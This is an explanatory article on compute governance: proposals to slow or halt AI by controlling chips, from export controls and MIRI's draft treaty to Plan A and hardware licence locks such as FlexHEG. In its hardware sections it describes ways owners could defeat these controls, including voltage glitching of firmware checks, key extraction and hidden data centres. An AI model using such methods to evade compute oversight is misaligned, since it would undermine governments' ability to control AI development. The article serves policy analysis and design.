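# Stopping AI by locking down computers: feasibility, costs and the risk of stagnation

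## What does it mean to stop AI by controlling computers?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer, slow or stop artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the computers it runs on. The most capable AI needs a great many computers, and these are physical objects that someone can count, lock or refuse to sell. Whoever controls enough of them can limit what AI anyone builds. Governments already do this in a modest way. In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues recount in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some people who fear advanced AI want to go much further, up to a complete halt.

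In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation available or used. It is used for training and inference. In training, software builds a model by running through a huge body of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. One training run takes vastly more calculation than one answer, but the answers add up. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates from around 2021 that put inference at 60 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work. The difference matters a good deal for controlling AI, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one copy of it may need only a few dozen, and small models run on a laptop.

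Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the first threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, so a month is more realistic. A single Nvidia H100, the AI chip analysts use as a unit of computing capacity ("H100-equivalents"), performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and would need about 3,000 years to reach the same threshold.

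### General-purpose computers and digital locks

A general-purpose computer is a machine that can run any program, given enough memory and time. This is possible because every program breaks down into a list of the same few simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, fetching one from memory or jumping to another line, and the computer's processor can carry out all of them. A laptop and a supercomputer differ in speed and capacity, but in principle they could run almost all the same programs. The writer Cory Doctorow, in *Dead canary in the coalmine*, calls this an "iron law of nature".

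Doctorow's talk *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011) compares computers with cars. A legislature can ban hands-free phones in cars, and the result is still a car. But nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except one forbidden one, because the processor runs that program using the same basic operations, such as adding and fetching, as any other. Engineers can instead take a complete computer and add a layer that checks each program and blocks unapproved ones.

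Such layers are commonly called digital rights management (DRM). They are technical locks that let someone other than a device's owner decide what the device may do. On a games console, for example, the manufacturer marks each approved game with a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Software marked this way is called signed code. The console checks the signature before starting a game, and won't run the game if the signature is missing or if anyone has altered the game since the manufacturer signed it. Without the lock, the console is an ordinary computer that could run a spreadsheet or a rival's game. Some consoles also guard the lock itself. According to Doctorow, Nintendo's 3DS checked its built-in software for tampering and disabled itself if it found any.

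Film and music companies made DRM famous, but it has spread well beyond copyright. The GNU Project's *Proprietary DRM*, a list kept by free-software campaigners, includes printers that reject other firms' ink and Polish trains whose software shut them down after a visit to an independent repair shop. A similar lock for AI would enforce the rules of a government or treaty body instead of a manufacturer's, and would block unapproved training runs.

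### AI chips and the companies that make them

An AI chip is a processor built for the large matrix calculations of AI and normally sold to data centres. It performs thousands of multiplications at once, whereas a laptop's main processor handles a varied stream of instructions a few at a time. It sits beside stacks of very fast memory, and quick links to other chips let thousands of them work on one model together. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay that sketches how a halt might work, says that an H100 chip cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and is tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than a consumer processor. An H100 draws about as much power as an average American home.

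Gaming graphics cards are much closer to AI chips than laptop processors are. AI chips were developed from graphics processors, which researchers started using to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012, at the beginning of the current era of AI. Today's gaming cards can also do many calculations in parallel, but they have less memory than AI chips and slower links to other cards. The US export rules of 2022 made exceptions for consumer-grade chips, and Sastry and colleagues warned that as those chips improve, people could use them for the purposes the rules were meant to prevent.

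Very few firms can produce an AI chip. US companies design most of them, with Nvidia ahead of AMD and Broadcom, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the largest supplier's share at about 86 per cent. Nvidia owns no factories and relies mainly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose only competitors at the leading edge are Samsung and Intel. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. These factories depend on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to Low, Turner and Dean (2026) in *A forecast of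 Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

How long this concentration will last is disputed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it may be temporary and gives two readings of China's progress. In one, China's chipmaking is generations behind in key segments; in the other, its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Low and colleagues take the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of when China will produce EUV machines at commercial scale. The two readings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Chinese firms already make notable AI chips, and older lithography can produce advanced chips, though considerably less efficiently. ASML's monopoly therefore raises the cost of good chips for a country outside the supply chain and limits how many it can make, but does not prevent it from making them.

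Compare the other ingredients of AI. A model needs data and algorithms as well as compute, and both are information. Once someone has published a method or a dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original changes nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. The same goes for a finished model whose developer has published its parameters, an "open-weight" model, which anyone with enough hardware can run. A chip can do only so much work in an hour, and while one user has it another does not. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable:

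- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone has switched on the cooling.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds the chip can unplug it or deny access.
- It is quantifiable: inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated.

The researchers rate compute high on all four criteria, and rate data, algorithms and human talent high on none. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the contrast with data and algorithms is hard to dispute. Compute is probably weakest on detectability. Satellites can find large data centres but can't show what runs inside them, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers. A data centre can also be hidden, at some expense. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that the diesel generators at Cheyenne Mountain, the US military's bunker in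 Colorado, could power around 10,000 advanced AI chips, and that a long training run there would need roughly one tank truck of fuel a day.

### Five degrees of control

Proposals to stop AI by controlling computers range from paperwork to a lock on every phone. They are listed here from least to most restrictive.

1. Registering large data centres. Owners tell a government where their big sites are and how much computing power they hold, as the American order of 2023 required. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, describes a stricter form, in which a developer gives notice before training a highly capable model and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before it grants access. The chips themselves stay as they are.

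2. Tracking every AI chip. A register records who owns each chip and where it is, which could expose hoards too small or too well hidden for a list of large sites to catch. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) outlines a version that follows each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility, with a presumption against any transfer outside the scheme.

3. Chips that need a licence to run. Here the games console's lock moves into the data centre: the chip slows down or stops unless it holds a current permission from some authority. The general term is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into a chip or its firmware that reports on, limits or stops what the chip does. Experts disagree wildly about whether rival states could rely on such mechanisms to check on each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates that run from two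 years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

4. Limits on chip production. Governments cap the number of new AI chips or stop making them altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, explains why factories deserve more worry than stockpiles: an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that builds up its own supply chain and then leaves the agreement can go on producing chips for many more.

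5. Locks on every device. Phones, laptops and home graphics cards would all refuse to run software that an authority had not approved, or would at least refuse AI software above some size.

The first four degrees are data-centre controls, meaning rules and locks that apply only to specialised AI chips and the sites that house them. The fifth is universal control, which applies to all computing devices. A government need not adopt the degrees in order. For instance, it could halt production without fitting a licence lock to the chips already in use.

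Limits on production are a borderline case between the two groups, because the same factories serve both markets. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), TSMC earned 74 per cent of its 2025 wafer revenue from its more advanced processes (7 nanometres and below). These processes produce phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips, so inspectors would have to check the ordinary chips too, to be sure that no AI chips were among them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that the two kinds differ enough for this to work with little effect on consumer hardware, but describes its ideas as first drafts that nobody should treat as authoritative.

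The type of control determines whether people can get around it, what it costs and whom it intrudes upon. A register of large data centres would place requirements on a few big companies. A licence lock on AI chips is DRM in the full sense, and Doctorow's objection applies to it, since AI chips are programmable too and scientists use the same hardware to simulate weather. But these chips have comparatively few owners, and inspectors could visit them. Locks on all computers would affect billions of owners, most of whom have no interest in training an AI model, and every programmer who wants to run a program that nobody has approved yet. Sastry and colleagues favour exploring several of the lighter measures, and they recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from any scheme.

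That exemption depends on dangerous AI continuing to need a large data centre. Each year, algorithmic progress (better methods) reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement fell far enough, a regulator who wanted the same protection would have to lower the threshold from clusters of many thousands of chips to small clusters, and then to hardware people keep at home.

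## Who has proposed it, and how far would each proposal go?

Most of the proposals come from a small circle of researchers and writers who think artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task) could kill everyone. They agree that nobody yet knows how to build it safely and that controlling chips is the best way to stop it. They disagree about how long a halt should last, and about what to do when better methods let small computers do what only data centres can do today.

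### Slowing every computer

The idea is older than the current AI boom. In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that governments could delay a dangerous technology by regulating chip factories. Moore's law is the long-running trend of chips holding more transistors and computing getting cheaper. Gwern had in mind whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think, which many people considered untrustworthy and possibly a threat to humanity's survival.

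He argues that global regulation of chip factories could delay brain emulation. Emulation needs between 10^18 and 10^43 operations a second on the estimates he cites, which supercomputers would reach at some point between 2019 and 2111. Reaching that level requires Moore's law to continue, which in turn requires mass production of cheap processors in ever more advanced factories. Those factories are so few and so expensive that a state could control them.

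Gwern expected ordinary AI to depend more on clever software than brain emulation would, so he thought slower chips would make AI more likely to arrive first. Ordinary AI has since turned out to need a great deal of hardware, and later writers have applied his argument to it, although he thought the argument fitted brain emulation better.

He also addressed the objection that regulation would scatter chipmaking among small workshops. He argued that the industry is concentrated because of extreme economies of scale, so small factories would make more expensive chips and progress would still slow. He compared the cost of one planned TSMC factory, over $26 billion, with that of the whole Manhattan Project, $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars. He gave little weight to Moore's law having held for 60 years, because nobody had seriously tried to stop it in that time.

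Gwern declined to argue that anyone should do this. He warned that it would hurt poor countries and makers of cheap devices in particular, and that "any delay in economic growth also kills". His scheme belongs to the fourth degree of control, limits on production, but it would affect everyone who owns a computer. The next one they bought would be no faster or cheaper, though nobody would lock the one they already had.

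### Ceilings on training

In a March 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI and lower the cap as algorithms improved. Armies would not be exempt. He also wanted governments to track every graphics processor sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

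He gave no figure for the ceiling and no point at which it would stop falling, so it could eventually drop to the level of home computers.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made a related proposal in his 2023 essay "Close the Gates" and developed it in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap both the total computation used to train a model and the speed at which anyone may run a finished one. The second cap would restrict someone who runs a permitted model on a vast number of chips, which a training cap alone would allow. It would also require a regulator to monitor inference, which runs constantly in every data centre that serves AI to customers. Aguirre wants to keep AI tools that do particular jobs and forbid systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once.

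### Eight chips or sixteen

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement proposes making it illegal for an individual to own more than "(say) eight" H100 chips without monitoring. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect very few people.

The supplement justifies the low number by comparing two mistakes. A limit that is too strict hampers a few people with interesting projects, while one that is too loose could kill everyone. If both are true, there is little point in working out exactly how large a data centre can safely be. Anyone who thinks extinction very unlikely will weigh the two mistakes differently. The same comparison could also justify a limit of four chips, or one, and the number stays at eight only because so few people own more.

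Two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), had already suggested in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the world prepare for a halt before deciding on one. Their first stage is to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to stop AI development worldwide on demand. The halt itself might last decades, but they think building the off switch should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need for a halt today.

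By November 2025 they and two colleagues had turned this into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is the most exact of all the proposals. It sets these limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must hand over their code and data for review beforehand, and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors, present at the site, must both approve the run in writing.
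- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

(The draft's own commentary describes the middle band as needing a report and no approval. The text of the article requires approval.)

The top limit is well below the compute developers now use to train leading models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by then between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. People could keep using these models. Many are open-weight and no government could recall them, so the draft restricts further training instead.

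A second rule would require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in one place or connected by fast cables. Governments would have 120 days to find all such groups and bring them into monitored facilities.

The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where reporting begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where training is banned. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the chip limit could therefore reach the reporting threshold quickly, but a banned run would take them about two years. A lower chip limit would be safer, but violations would be harder to find. The drafters think inspectors could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They call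 these figures guesses and mention that the limit might have to fall to eight.

An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the scheme, and either country could veto a decision. The council could also cap annual production of AI chips, but production would continue, and existing versions of services such as ChatGPT would remain available. The restrictions would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving AI safety problems, which the drafters expect to take "potentially decades".

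### Why the draft treaty bans research

A treaty meant to last decades has to cope with algorithmic progress. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI falls to a third each year. A limit on chips would have to fall at the same rate, so a limit of 16 H100s would drop to less than one within three years. The drafters write that any verification scheme short of a draconian one would fail after a few years, because eventually "widespread consumer computers would become dangerous".

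The draft also restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, entirely new approaches to AI, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The drafters say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary because progress in algorithms would otherwise undo whatever the controls on chips achieved.

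The research ban is therefore the part of the treaty that protects ordinary computers from control. It would also be the hardest part for inspectors to check, because developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and some common hardware. If the ban failed to stop much of this research, the council could lower the thresholds, and the commentary suggests that it might also have to restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

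One of the draft's rules would cover ordinary chips from the first day. Members could sell non-AI chips to each other freely, but would need authorisation to sell advanced ones to countries outside the treaty. "Advanced" means made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes practically every modern phone and laptop processor. For a country that refused to sign, the treaty would therefore restrict much more than data centres.

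MIRI's draft relies at first on inspectors who visit data centres, because MIRI does not trust the locks in today's chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, relies more on the hardware. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines the second, third and fourth degrees of control. Governments would track chips and their buyers and cap production. Tamper-proof limits inside each chip would stop it after a set amount of calculation unless it held a licence to continue.

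### Plan A: slowing down until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an uncontrolled race ends in disaster. In July 2026 it published a proposed remedy, *AI 2040: Plan A*, written by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but a deal between the United States and China delays it to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the message as slowing down something that people cannot prevent for ever.

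Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text but is not a named author, lists the rules for hardware in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them would register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove which code they were running. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

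Some of this exists already. Alexander points to American rules from January 2026 that require chipmakers to vet their customers and their customers' customers, and to have an outside laboratory check each chip's performance. The rules are part of a policy of selling certain chips to China.

Under Plan A, the two governments would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, rather than fix a FLOP limit as MIRI's draft does (Alexander, *Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Training would speed up again in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matched the most gifted humans. Those systems, confined to guarded data centres, would spend years working out how to make more powerful ones safe. From 2030 companies could no longer train new open-weight models, although nobody would hunt for the old ones. Companies would instead have to publish their research,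 so that others with enough chips could build something comparable.

The main reason not to wait longer is that treaties break down. Alexander cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely lasted two years. A country could also hide some chips and catch up after a decade or so. Better methods would in time make it possible to build dangerous AI on a university's computers, and then neither side could be sure the other was keeping the deal. Governments can slow that process cheaply, Alexander writes, but stopping it altogether might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. He adds his own reason, that a longer delay means more time without AI's help against pandemics and nuclear war.

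Plan A accepts a deadline to avoid the controls that a permanent halt might need. Its one provision for consumer devices is that, if production were heading for about twice today's level, governments might limit it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that they put the risk of such a deal collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years at about 48 per cent. Friedman objects that they assume the political transformation the rest of the plan depends on. Another critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, accepts that the plan would make computing visible to both governments but finds no procedure for them to then decide anything. This is a serious gap because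 the two rivals would have to agree on a new level each time the ceiling moved.

### Longer halts, fewer chips

Plan A also sketches an alternative, Plan S, which would go further and aim for a pause of more than 25 years. After publication, the AI Futures Project called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A", although it had worked out Plan S in much less detail. A commenter who had helped produce the scenario suggested a hybrid, "Plan A*", in which governments would let research on algorithms continue but severely restrict the supply of chips. He thought the restriction alone could gain 15 to 30 years. This reverses MIRI's priorities, and if algorithms do improve threefold a year, it is hard to see how a chip shortage could hold AI back for that long. The supporters' best answer is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage would slow algorithmic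 progress too.

Others would dismantle the supply chain. Governments would shut the most advanced chip factories, buy out their owners, pay people to hand in AI chips, and destroy the lithography machines and the equipment for making them. The teams who know how to run it all would disperse. Advocates present this as the way to avoid surveillance, since nobody has to monitor the use of chips that don't exist. They also argue that consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years.

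It also directly addresses Plan A's worry that the race would resume as soon as an ordinary pause broke down. The draft agreement estimates that a country starting without chips or factories might need a decade or more to build what it needed, giving other governments plenty of time to react. MIRI still chose to keep the chips because it wanted to preserve the benefits of existing AI and thought inspectors could prevent misuse. The advocates' claim about consumers looks optimistic. The factories that make AI chips also make phone and laptop processors, so unless part of them stayed open under guard, new devices would have to use older, less efficient chips.

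The most extreme option, considered in a 2025 post on LessWrong, an internet forum where many of these ideas first appear, is to allow only computers no more powerful than those of 1985. The reasoning is sound in a narrow sense. If nobody can rule out that a future algorithm will let dangerous AI run on a laptop, the only limit certain to work is one that eliminates laptops. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, performed at most about two billion operations a second and would have needed more than 150,000 years to reach even the lowest threshold in MIRI's treaty. But such a rule would outlaw practically every computer, phone and server now in use, and with them most of modern banking, medicine and communication.

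### The bill in Congress

The legislation closest to these ideas is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in late September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced system. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Judging by press accounts, the bill does not appear to regulate hardware. The Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentions no chip register, limits on chip ownership or locks on chips. It says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

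To enforce the ban, the new department would need a way to tell which projects count as "most advanced". Compute is the obvious measure, so rules about data centres could follow. Sanders has separately called for a moratorium on building data centres, which would restrict hardware more crudely.

### How the proposals compare

None of the serious proposals would impose universal controls now, but three foresee a problem with ordinary computers later. Plan A specifies when it might restrict consumer chips. MIRI's draft treaty warns that home computers will become dangerous if research continues, and the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book concedes that AI's need for enormous computing power "won't last forever". Both propose banning research in response. The ceiling Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 could also reach home computers if it kept falling. The table leaves out Plan A* and includes,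 for comparison, the 1985 post and Gwern's essay, which recommended nothing.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Threshold | Who enforces it | How long | Ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern, 2012 | Chip factories | None | A world body or states | Open | Dearer and slower to improve |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Large training runs | A falling ceiling, no figure | States, by force if necessary | Indefinitely | Affected if the ceiling falls far enough |
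| Aguirre, 2023–25 | Training and running powerful AI | Caps on total compute and on speed | National laws and a treaty | Open | Left alone |
| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Owning AI chips; research | About 8 H100s | Governments | Open | Left alone |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training, AI chips, research | 10^24 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | US–China council | Potentially decades | Left alone, except chip sales to non-members |
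| Compute Pause Button, 2025 | AI chips and their production | Limits built into chips | Governments and the chips' own locks | Open | Left alone |
| Plan A, 2026 | AI chips, data centres, new open-weight models | A rising ceiling on capabilities | US and China | Until about 2040 | Possible limits if output nears double |
| Plan S, 2026 | Advanced AI development | Outline only | A global agreement | Over 25 years | Outline only |
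| Dismantling the supply chain | AI chips and advanced factories | The most advanced chips | States, by treaty | Open | Older chips in new devices |
| LessWrong post, 2025 | All computers | The power of a 1985 machine | Open | Open | Almost all illegal |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence and advanced AI | Defined by capability | A new US department | Permanent ban; temporary pause | No hardware rules reported |

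## How would a chip refuse forbidden AI work?

The Compute Pause Button and the later stages of Plan A depend on chips that stop when a government withholds permission. No company sells such a chip, but many of the parts exist. Nvidia's H100 leaves the factory with secret keys inside, checks the signature on its built-in software before starting, and can count its own operations. Nvidia added these features mainly to protect customers who rent chips in someone else's data centre and to help programmers find faults. A licence lock would combine them and let an outside authority decide whether the chip keeps running.

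### The lock, step by step

The lock uses the same kind of signature as a games console. The signer signs with a secret number called the private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to forge one.

1. **A key fixed in the chip.** The factory writes the licensing authority's public key into permanent memory, where no later software can change it. It also gives each chip a private key of its own, so that the chip can prove its identity.

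2. **Signed firmware.** The chip checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level code that operates it, and won't start if the signature is wrong. It also rejects versions older than a number held in secure memory, because an owner could otherwise reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

3. **A licence that expires.** The firmware looks for a licence, a short signed message that permits a certain amount of work. The chip generates a random number for each licence and the authority includes it in the message, so nobody can use the same licence twice.

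4. **A counter.** Every operation reduces the remaining allowance. At full speed, an H100 would use up about 6 × 10^20 operations in a week.

5. **Refusal.** If the allowance runs out before a new licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down. A scheme from RAND, an American research institute, would cut it to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel already sells something similar, a service that unlocks extra functions in processors its customers have bought.

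A chip can be designed to stop when its permission to run expires, and its owner can't forge a new permission. A signal telling the chip to stop would be less reliable, because the owner controls every cable into the building and could block it. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call expiry the only reliable way to build a remote off switch.

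If a licence only limits the number of operations, an owner who expected a ban could leave chips idle and save the allowance for later. An end date on the licence would prevent this, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't set back.

The lock also has to withstand physical tampering by the chip's owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack on signed firmware. The attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the voltage just as the chip checks the signature, which can make the chip accept a false one. Designers can defend against this by making the chip repeat the check, but locks on other devices have a mixed record against determined owners.

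James Petrie has also designed a lock that would be spread across the whole chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes thousands of small blocks that would each check the licence separately and control some circuitry that the chip can't work without. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks instead of a single lock. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the lock would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a per cent. According to the paper, however, 40,000 transistors probably don't leave enough room for defences against people who tamper with the voltage or deduce the keys from a block's power use.

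### Attestation, location and neighbours

The same keys also allow remote attestation, in which a device sends cryptographic proof of which software it is running. An inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs the hash and the random number together. The inspector then compares the hash with that of the approved program. Because the random number is new, the owner can't reuse an earlier answer.

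Attestation makes it hard to lie about what a chip ran, but it doesn't stop the owner from running something else and not reporting it. An authority could address this by withholding the next licence until it had received attestations for the work done under the last one. In early 2025, Nvidia's attestation didn't cover jobs spread over many machines, which is how developers train all the leading models.

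A location check uses the speed of light. A trusted computer, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light can travel only that far and back in that time. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. The check can usually only tell which country a chip is in, which is enough to notice that a chip sold to Norway is no longer in Europe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's private key and uses it in another machine at the original location.

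A chip can also hold a list of approved chips. Before a job starts, it encrypts its outgoing data so that only the chips on the list can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. If the list has a maximum length and the chip can send data to everything else only slowly, this limits the size of a cluster. US officials have asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte a second outside an approved group, compared with the up to 900 gigabytes a second that the H100's fast links carry.

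Such a cap would appeal strongly to a regulator, who would not need to know what a small cluster was doing. But it works only if training a powerful model requires fast links, and researchers are finding ways to train over slower ones. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, and nobody knows whether the methods will work for the largest ones.

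### FlexHEG: rules that several governments can change

A lock built for today's AI could be useless in five years, so the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would let governments change the rules after the chips had left the factory. The design comes from an idea by the researcher David Dalrymple, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned Petrie and colleagues to develop it.

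A FlexHEG has two main parts. The first is a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing between them. The second is a sealed enclosure around both chips. If someone cuts into it, the device erases its secret keys, and it can destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The design would be public so that each government's experts could look for back doors, and inspectors could take apart randomly chosen devices to check them against the published design.

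The rules are software, and a new set would take effect only if certain states, or a large majority of those taking part, signed it. Chips could require an update every three months, say, and stop working if they did not get one. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could not simply cancel the rules on its own chips, though it could start making chips without the lock.

FlexHEG could also let a developer prove facts about a training run without exposing trade secrets. Each guarantee processor would issue a signed receipt for the work its chip had done. The processors could then combine their receipts to show that the total number of operations used to train a model was below a legal limit, without revealing the total or how the developer had used it.

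Receipts can even rule out secret training above a given size. A thousand H100s can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in thirty days. If the receipts show that permitted work and idle time account for all but 10^22 of these, secret training on those chips used at most 10^22 operations that month, which is the threshold below which MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone train without permission.

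Dalrymple's original vision went further, with chips that would have checked every rule by themselves, reported to nobody, and blocked any future rule that forced them to report. No authority would have needed to know where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably out of reach, at least for early versions, because many safety rules are too vague for a machine to check and nobody would trust an untested lock enough to do without inspections. Their version therefore includes a register of owners, occasional visits and some sharing of information, which gives up much of the privacy that made the idea appealing.

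The enclosure is also an engineering problem, because an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through the wall without giving an attacker a way in. Banks and other firms have long used sealed devices to protect cryptographic keys, and nobody has publicly broken the best ones on sale today. Petrie and Aarne think a determined state probably could, but they don't know how much effort each device would take. That matters because a state that had to spend a month in a laboratory on each chip could break only a small fraction of 100,000 chips.

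### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a much simpler lock in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on technologies that favour defence over attack. Every industrial AI chip would need three signatures a week to keep running, each from a different international body, at least one of which would have no military ties. If warning signs appeared, the bodies could stop signing and cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Buterin regards this as a fallback in case legal liability for harm caused by AI proves too weak.

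Every chip would use the same signatures, so nobody could keep one company's chips running while stopping its rivals', or quietly exempt an army whose chips had the lock. The chip would not need to identify the program it was running, so the scheme avoids the problem of recognising forbidden work. However, a pause would stop all work on those chips, including weather forecasts and medical research.

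Better methods would offset some of the effect of cutting computing power for a year or two. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. At that rate, each operation would achieve nine times as much after two years, so a 90 per cent cut in hardware would leave developers with about 90 per cent of their former capacity, and a 99 per cent cut would leave them with about 9 per cent. The shortage of chips would probably slow those improvements, though. Buterin himself calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, and expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever today's supercomputers can in about five years.

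### What engineers could build now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms, including most of those above, by how close they are to being ready for use. Some appear at two levels because they have both an easy version and a hard one.

| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
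| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, customer identity checks, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant operation counters, off switches, FlexHEG, proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several governments' signatures, networking limits built into chips |

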